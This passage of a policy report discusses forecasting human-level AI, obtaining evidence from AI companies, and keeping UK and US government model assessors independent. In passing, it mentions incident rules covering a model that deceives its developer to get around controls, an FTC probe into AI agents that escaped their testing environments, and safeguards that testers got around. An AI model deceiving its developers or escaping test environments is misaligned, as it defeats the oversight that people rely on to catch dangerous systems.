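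Surveys don't really support the common sceptical claim that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected an even chance of it by some date between 2040 and 2050. LEAP's experts still give 2050, if AGI arrives this century, so the date has barely moved in 13 years and the wait has shrunk. Daniel Kokotajlo's record is more mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median stayed at 2027 from 2022 until early 2025, so his expected wait fell from five years to two. By August 2025 he had moved his median to the end of 2029, which brought the wait back to more than four years.

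A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back and still be forecasting well. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened stays about six and a half years away until it happens. A forecaster waiting for a single breakthrough can reasonably keep moving the date for this reason, but one extending a steady trend can't, because each year the trend continues should bring the date a year closer.

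The main problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it has never existed. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk were close to zero. Officials therefore can't simply adopt the AGI date given by the forecasters with the best Brier scores.

Scores still help, because they separate careful forecasters from careless ones. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which teams of academics forecast world events. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, called the top 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept that rank the following year. If rank depended only on luck, almost none would have. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored far below both superforecasters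 and experts.

Answered questions can also be evidence against a general view of AI. On the four AI questions in that tournament, experts gave the actual outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Advances in the same kind of model produced all four outcomes, so they weren't independent, and multiplying the four ratios to get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view would overstate the evidence. Treating the outcomes as a single result gives a typical ratio of about 2.8 to 1. An official who had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts a weight of 74% and the superforecasters 26%. In 2022 the experts gave AGI a 9% chance by 2030 and the superforecasters 1%, so the new weights would have raised her estimate only from 5% to about 7%. Track records deserve some weight, but here they matter less than developments in AI since 2022.

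### Running a forecasting exercise

In April 2020 the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal website on which officials forecast world events. The Economist reported in 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts within a year of its launch. They used only public information, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time. A department could run a similar exercise on AI, adding outside specialists and using the three claims about 2030 set out earlier as its long-term questions.

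Each short-term question should bear on those claims and have a deadline within a year. For example:

- Will payroll managers prefer the AI's work in more than 60 of the 100 assignments in the next round of tests?
- Will METR publish an 80% time horizon above 40 hours by 30 June 2027?
- Will Epoch AI find by the end of 2027 that a model meets its standard for employees on at least one task?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) includes a question on whether the US government would adopt restrictions explicitly aimed at developing frontier models by 31 July 2026. In December 2025, the crowd put the probability at 11%. The question is a useful pattern for policy forecasts because it specifies who has to act and by when. People could still disagree about what counts as "explicitly", so the organisers should appoint a judge before forecasting starts.

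Conditional forecasts can help show which questions are worth asking. Suppose a panel gives the claim about typical workers a 30% chance and thinks AI is equally likely to pass or fail the payroll test in 2027. It would raise its estimate to 45% if AI passed and lower it to 15% if AI failed. The payroll question is then well worth asking, unlike a question whose answer would move the estimate by only one point, however easy that question is to score. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) tried this approach with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted what would follow from several hypothetical test results.

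A panel of about 60 could combine AI researchers, superforecasters, economists and people who work in the occupations the claim covers. It should include both people who expect human-level AI soon and people who think it is decades away. Staff from AI companies can take part if the organisers label their answers and report them separately. Each panellist should record a probability before seeing anyone else's, then read the others' reasons and revise. An hour's training in probability is worthwhile, as it improved accuracy by roughly 10% in IARPA's forecasting tournament.

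The organisers should require a written reason for every forecast. Epoch AI could explain why people underestimated Cybench scores only because a few dozen of them had written down their reasons. Many had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. That was a mistake about what companies would publish, so it is no reason to distrust their understanding of the technology.

For each question, the organisers should score the panel's median forecast as well as each member's. In the 2022 tournament, medians were better than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. The organisers should also score the two simple rules, which predict no change and a continuation of the current trend. If the panel's forecasts are no more accurate than the trend rule after two years, the department could save money by extending the trend itself.

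It takes many questions to tell who is better. If two forecasters' average Brier scores really differ by 0.03, and the gap between them typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next, the organisers need about

(1.96 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 170

questions before the difference stands out from luck. With 25 new questions a quarter, that takes almost two years, so a department that wants tested forecasters by 2029 should start in early 2027. It should repeat the long-term questions every quarter too, since METR's results nearly overtook a LEAP forecast within weeks.

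AI models could be added to the panel at little cost. Some researchers have concluded that models already match superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) criticizes their method because it often uses questions that already have answers, which can leak into the data. On Metaculus's tests with new questions, professional forecasters still outperformed every individual AI system. The department should score AI forecasts on the same questions as the panel's and exclude them from the panel's median until their scores justify including them.

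## Obtaining evidence that companies hold

A few companies already have records of much of what forecasters have to guess. Outsiders can't see the models a company hasn't released, their scores in internal tests, what the company plans to train next, or how much of its research is already done by AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

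In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access. It was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, on general sale since February, had completed less than a third of the steps on average. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. The public got access to a model of the same class on 9 June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk since the April announcement. Anthropic's voluntary decision to publish therefore did much to change government policy.

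OpenAI's loss figures from November allow a rough estimate of another hidden lead. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the company's unreleased model equals about ten weeks of progress at the rate since February, or 16 months at the older rate.

If the best unreleased model is six months ahead of the public ones and the trend stays the same, every projected date comes six months earlier. Undisclosed information about research automation could matter much more, because automation affects the trend's doubling time. An official who can get only one kind of evidence should therefore request information about research automation rather than access to the newest model.

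### Should governments do their own monitoring?

The best-known case for government monitoring of AI is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argued that governments learned about AI mainly by convening experts now and then, which was too slow to keep up with the technology. They warned that new products would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with hurried and badly informed laws, and that companies would pay for measurements that served their own commercial interests.

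They wanted governments to track AI continuously, much as they track inflation. Officials would choose the questions and keep the core data, although universities and companies could do some of the work. Monitoring AI in-house would tie the results to real decisions, teach civil servants technical skills, and give the government tools it could reuse.

The reaction to Mythos fits their prediction about surprise, but part of their plan is outdated. They expected public research and products to provide most of the data, and they ruled out privileged access to companies' intellectual property. A government that followed that plan in April 2026 would have tested Opus 4.6 but not Mythos. Their case for in-house staff is now stronger, because governments need people who can understand confidential evidence.

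Cost is the simplest objection. Twenty specialists at £150,000 each would cost £3 million a year, far less than the £2 billion for AI projects that Lord Leong cited. Computing and human comparison groups would cost extra. Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with small pilots that a particular department needs, because money is most likely to be wasted on a measuring body that nobody consults.

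Companies also worry that an official might pass trade secrets, such as a training method, to a rival or take them to her next job. But checking a predicted date mostly requires scores, totals and dates, not the methods behind them. An official can learn that a company needed a sixth of last year's compute to reach the same score without learning how it did so. If assessors need to see more, a contract can restrict what they do with the information. But outsiders then can't check the assessors' work, as happened when Anthropic redacted much of METR's report.

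Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without safeguards. Governments can avoid holding a second copy of the weights by sending assessors to work on the company's own computers. The assessors' findings would still need protection, since a list of the systems a model can break into would help an attacker. Each extra person with access adds some risk, which is a good reason to keep the team small.

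Government assessment is worthwhile even though METR, Epoch AI and others already do this work, because they depend on companies' invitations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Some duplication is also useful. METR couldn't tell why its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell when it included other companies' models, and a second team with access to those companies might find out.

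### Public data and bought access

Data from research papers, benchmark scores and chip sales costs little to collect, and anyone can check the conclusions drawn from it. Forecasters get most of their trends from this data. But companies choose what to publish, and often publish it months late. Securities filings are more reliable. For example, the spending commitments in Anthropic's filings are better evidence of how fast it plans to grow than a speech by its chief executive.

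A department can also buy access to a model like any other customer. It can then test the model on secret questions of its own without telling the developer what they are for, so the developer has no chance to prepare. This is the cheapest way to run something like the payroll test.

A government that buys access to AI models can test only those on sale, and may not be able to test even those fully. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so a tester could measure the wrong one. A government that is a large customer can bargain for more, for instance by making a contract conditional on the company sharing internal test scores or giving early notice of its next model, but the company can refuse those terms.

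### Voluntary tests and the White House accord

Governments have mostly relied on developers' consent to see models before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies may not use this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

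The length of access limits which assessments can be completed. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. METR can normally measure a model's time horizon in 30 days, but its assessment of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, which only the draft's 90-day limit would have allowed.

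Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August. CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and criticised having the same agency set and apply the standard.

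The framework has two larger gaps when used to assess a claim about human-level AI. It tests hacking, so a model could become much better at law, management or biology without officials finding out. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so they would not apply if a company kept its best model in-house to do AI research, although the company could still ask the government to assess a model under development.

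A second voluntary arrangement is broader but gives officials less direct access. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

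The accord is nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

The accord could produce useful evidence, because the controls are supposed to monitor what models can do. But IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the controls must cover. If the definition includes general ability and research automation, the auditors will collect much of what an official needs. She should ask for both to be included before the companies write their standards in January, and request copies of the reports that go to the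 boards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Both arrangements have this limit, so companies are free to withhold evidence. Those with the most reason to do so are behind their rivals or far ahead of what they have said publicly.

### What the law makes companies report

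The best-known American laws on frontier models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing before either became law, explained that the bills required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they keep their models secure. Companies must also report serious incidents. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state definitions of an incident involve either actual harm, such as injury or loss of property, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

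California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is one of the few American rules that cover unreleased models. But the summaries only have to address catastrophic risk, so the rule would not require a company to disclose that an unreleased model could do any office job.

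SB 53 has another gap, which few people could have foreseen when California passed it in 2025. It counts a model as frontier only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, so some of the world's most capable models may fall below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance around the world. If so, other governments may copy the threshold.

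The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model before its training ends. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines.

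These are the strongest powers now in force for checking a claim about timing, but the Act covers models that companies put on the European market. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market, so the Commission gets much less information about models that companies keep for their own researchers. The evaluations also concern systemic risks rather than professional skills such as accountancy.

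According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around rules that require developers to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks can help officials judge timelines when they include a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as dramatic, so the company's statements about whether it has reached that threshold are evidence of how fast its research is moving. Officials should check who verified those statements.

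### Subpoenas, hearings and disclosures by staff

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

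Subpoenas can uncover what people wrote before they knew a regulator would read it. An internal forecast that contradicted a chief executive's public one would be valuable evidence. But the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices rather than general progress in AI, so it could investigate a forecast only if it suspected a company of using it to deceive customers. Investigations are also slow, and a company that expects one may write less down.

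Legislators can ask several company heads the same question in a hearing and compare the answers a year later. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposes a committee of both houses of the US Congress to deal with the danger of automated AI research. Such a committee could ask each laboratory what share of research hours AI has taken over, but it would have trouble testing the answers without documents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips sent to a particular customer. The two disagreed even though chips can be counted.

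Employees can tell officials which documents to ask for. Someone who ran a test would know if the company had left it out of its published report, but few outsiders would. Speaking up can put employees' jobs at risk. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account, but other employees who heard it may still keep quiet.

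SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. That may not cover an engineer who knows that her company expects to automate all its research by next summer. A government that wants to hear from her would have to extend the protection to reports of misleading statements about what models can do. It would also need someone who can check her claims, because most employees see only part of a company's work and some are wrong about it.

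### Evaluators inside companies

Resident evaluators would work at a company permanently, with access to its models, test results and staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants. The closest example in AI is METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which revealed that the company's private estimate of its speed-up was higher than its public one. Resident evaluators could repeat that comparison every quarter and notice changes soon after they happened. They could still miss a project that the company concealed, and they might come to share the company's views.

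In September, Amodei offered to admit outside evaluators. The next day Senator Schiff, a Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that a law was needed to require independent monitors at every company. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

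The proposals differ on whether they would let officials check a claim about timing:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Use for checking a date |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations | Low. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and its audits and reports concern catastrophic risk. |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with government approval needed before release | Moderate. Officials would see how much better each new release was, but could miss models that companies keep for themselves. |
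| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or external use | High, if the evaluators also measure general ability. |

The original FRONTIER Act of July already emphasized risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments among the bill's requirements. An auditor could follow all of these rules without recording how quickly a company's models were improving.

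SAFE AI goes furthest because it would let CAISI, the American testing body, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". To enforce such a limit, CAISI would have to test a company's best models repeatedly on the same tasks, and an official could use those scores to check a forecast. If CAISI never set a limit, or defined "capabilities" as hacking and weapons, the official would be little better off than under the executive order. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' summary, is about dangers and doesn't mention measuring general progress.

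Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months (2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 23). The evidence would come too late to test forecasts of automated research in 2027, but in time to test claims about the end of 2030. CAISI would also need enough staff to keep up with every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about an earlier proposal, whose testing requirement would have been only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

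None of the three bills is law, and SAFE AI has one Republican backer. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Any of the bills could cover timing by requiring each developer to run a fixed set of general tests on its most capable model every quarter, whether or not it planned to release the model. The developer would give the regulator the scores and the share of research hours that AI had taken over. The regulator would choose the tests and rerun a sample itself. Without waiting for Congress, the AI Security Institute and CAISI could request the same figures from the companies whose models they already test, and record which companies refuse.

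## Keeping the government's assessors independent and competent

The people best able to interpret the evidence a government obtains have often worked for the companies they are assessing. They may also report to a minister who has already told the public what AI will do.

### How assessors lose their independence

An assessor can depend too much on AI companies, on political leaders or on one school of thought. An assessor who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften her criticism of the current one, even if the company asks for nothing. Political pressure can make an estimate too early or too late. An early date strengthened von der Leyen's case for a flexible budget, while a government that doesn't want to regulate AI would prefer a late one. A department that hires only people who left AI companies in alarm, or only academics who have long doubted language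 models, will get one-sided advice even if nobody interferes.

| Independence from | Signs that an assessor has lost it |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Companies that give more access get milder reports. Conclusions change after a company sees the draft. Assessors take jobs at companies they have just tested. |
| Political leaders | Reports appear only when they help a minister. Estimates change after an election although the evidence hasn't. Directors leave suddenly. |
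| One school of thought | Forecasts miss in the same direction year after year. Reports never include a dissenting view. |

Legislators can check whether forecasts are one-sided by counting how many were too early and how many were too late. An unbiased forecaster should make both errors about equally often. If the errors were independent, ten forecasts would all be too late by chance only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). But errors in AI forecasts are correlated, so ten forecasts may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, and the check needs several years of published forecasts.

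### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is roughly £60 million a year, based on the Associated Press's report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the American centre's $10 million was about an eighth of the British budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October, which would raise its annual budget by half if spread over four years.

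The institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' consent. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let it test their models before release, although companies had agreed to this at a summit the year before (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). Access has improved since, and the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch this year. A peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had launched them anyway (UK Parliament record, 16 June). The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay such launches. In October 2025, when another peer asked about binding powers, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

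The assessors' lack of power to block a product matters less for checking a predicted date than for preventing harm. A company may show more to scientists who can't block its product than to a regulator who can, though it can also refuse to show the scientists anything.

The AI Security Institute has kept publishing since its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In May and June 2026 it published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It also released parts of its testing software, so outsiders can look for faults in its methods.

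Ministers decide what the institute works on. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). That remit leaves out tests of ordinary work, like the one for payroll clerks. The October package also included £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs, and ministers could use some of it to pay for such tests.

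The prime minister has had easier access to the AI Security Institute than Parliament has. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee requested almost two months earlier. Until the end of that month, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Having one person in both jobs gets test results to Downing Street quickly, but it also gives the prime minister's adviser a stake in defending the institute's work.

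The best recent evidence of how independent the institute is comes from the letter, signed by its directors, that Burnham received in November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors believe there is evidence that AI is speeding up the development of new models. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported.

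The letter's warnings suited a prime minister who had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies next year. The doubts were less useful to him, but the directors included them anyway, which is a good sign. However, the institute published the letter because he asked it to. Its independence will face a harder test when it has a finding that he would rather keep quiet.

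### The American centre

The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI to emphasise standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the new name is no evidence that the government thinks superintelligence has arrived. An official who reads in an American document that hospitals are adopting super intelligence should assume it means ordinary AI.

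By November the centre was short of money and had no permanent director. If each employee costs $330,000 a year with overheads, its $10 million would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been filling in.

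The centre has also stopped publishing. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said that the administration had told the centre to end its public reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, whose department includes the centre, had invited both men to help manage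 it six months before. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did, because they no longer see the findings.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since the British institute is close to the prime minister and was promised £120 million this autumn, enough to fund the American centre for 16 years. Closeness to a leader does less damage when assessors publish regularly, because anyone can compare what they found with what the leader says. If CAISSI gets more money but still can't publish, the president will be better informed, but Congress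 and the public won't.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want better testing, but it may also prefer one federal tester to separate rules in many states, so its support is only weak evidence that the centre is a demanding assessor.

### Other American bodies that could estimate a date

Trump announced on 4 October that the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the FTC, and the heads of Pentagon research and federal personnel would lead his Super Intelligence Force. The group has no budget or legal authority of its own, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that it will complete a report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The report is to cover AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibilities. It could include a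 view on when AI will surpass human intelligence, but it doesn't have to.

Trump has also commissioned a report from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House described it to the Associated Press as a report on risks and did not mention dates, so legislators should ask whether it will cover timing. They should also ask which council members have money in AI companies, because presidents draw the members from outside government, including from industry.

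A third body has a clearer duty to consider timing. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to have an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include analysing the likely path of technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Legislators should ask for its probabilities and the evidence behind them as well as its recommendations. The report may not be independent of the Super Intelligence Force's, because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, helps lead the Force. If the two reports agree, legislators should also find out whether both bodies used the same briefings.

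### Separating the standard from the test

The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set and apply the classified standard in Trump's hacking tests, because nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. If the agency set the threshold too high, it would keep finding that no model qualified, which would seem to confirm that there was little to worry about.

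The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint some federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These research organisations, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work for the government under long-term agreements that limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement to approve cloud computing services.

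This would do more to protect assessors from the companies than from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors one of the four centres the federation suggests, which is run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre could still find technical errors, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether its sponsor had set the right standard.

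The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The 30 days the order allows would still be tight. If handing over the model took a week and agreeing on the result took another, the assessor would have only 16 days for testing. Checking the standard itself would not cause a delay, because an outside centre could do it before any model arrived.

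Secrecy is a bigger problem, and the proposal only partly solves it. Assessors with security clearance could correct the NSA's mistakes without the public learning of them. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about the testing framework. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government then released 132 pages, which revealed very little. At the end of October, the government refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

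Britain could end up with the same double role. Burnham wants the AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards, and has offered companies its services as an independent evaluator, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). If the institute helps write the standards and then tests models against them, someone else should check both the standards and the tests. The institute's Australian counterpart agreed in May to share research findings with it, and could repeat a sample of the tests.

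### Pay, shares and free computing

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, and most American federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000. The leading companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. But governments can offer other benefits, such as the chance to examine several companies' models and influence national policy. Two- or three-year posts may appeal to people who wouldn't give up a company salary permanently.

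Recruits from AI companies know which tests a developer can game and which records to ask for, but they may still own shares in their former employers. Suppose an assessor earns £100,000 and holds £1 million of stock in her former employer. If her critical report lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose £50,000, or six months' pay. Governments should require such recruits to sell their shares before they start, and should ask whether they have signed any agreement not to criticise a former employer, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign.

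Assessors recruited from AI companies should not work on their former employer's models for a year or two. A ban on everyone who has worked at an AI company in the past five years would exclude most people with experience of current models. Someone from OpenAI could meanwhile test Anthropic's models, but she might be too hard on a former rival, so each team should include people with different backgrounds. Assessors who leave should also wait a year or two before joining a company whose models they tested, because the hope of a job can influence someone as much as loyalty to a former employer.

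Free computing creates another kind of dependence. In October the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice what the government is putting into the laboratory and more than its additional funding for the AI Security Institute, which tests both companies' models. The laboratory and the institute do different jobs, and the credits may help the laboratory detect dangerous diseases. But a minister who relies on the credits has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that provide them.

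The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. Assessors can learn a lot from working with a company, but the people who run the joint research shouldn't also assess the company's models.

An underfunded assessor may reach wrong conclusions as well as lose its independence. The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Assessors who pay the normal price for computing can keep testing after a dispute with the supplier.

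### Relying on outside evaluators

Hiring outside evaluators is quicker than building a government team, but they have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, the mathematics test described earlier, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing so earlier, and Epoch later admitted it should have pushed harder to be open. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but people who read about the record had a right to know who paid for the test.

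METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still needs their permission to see confidential evidence and, as Anthropic's redactions showed, to publish it. On 30 November Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. These experts would also need the company's permission to publish, unless somebody else made that decision.

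METR is under political pressure as well. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, is investigating METR, OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. There may be good reasons to examine METR's part, but an evaluator may hesitate to contradict a government that is investigating it.

Donors can narrow the range of opinion without interfering in anyone's results. Much of the money for independent research on advanced AI comes from people who worry that it could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, the charity for which Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 forecast, has also funded Epoch, and Cotra now works at METR. These researchers publish their methods and often disagree, so their work deserves attention. But an official who finds that Cotra's forecast, Epoch and METR all support an early date shouldn't count them as three independent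 sources. She could pay a sceptical team to analyse the same data.

The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord have the most direct conflict of interest, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the auditors and pay them from it.

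### What can stay secret

Assessors have to keep some things secret, such as unused test questions and instructions that would help someone make a weapon. But they can publish a result such as a model passing 55 of 100 payroll assignments, because it wouldn't help an attacker.

American car-safety officials crash cars into walls and publish the results. AI assessors could likewise publish the result of every test, with the model, date and cost. If a company objects to a passage in a report, the assessors should decide whether to remove it, and say how much they removed and why. They could send the full report to a committee of legislators with security clearance, along with a list of requests that companies refused.

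A fixed publication schedule would make political interference easier to see. If the assessors had to publish every six months, legislators would know something was wrong when a report didn't appear.

### Questions for a legislator

A legislator can judge an assessor without being an expert on AI. Neither the British institute nor the American centre would do well on all of these questions today:

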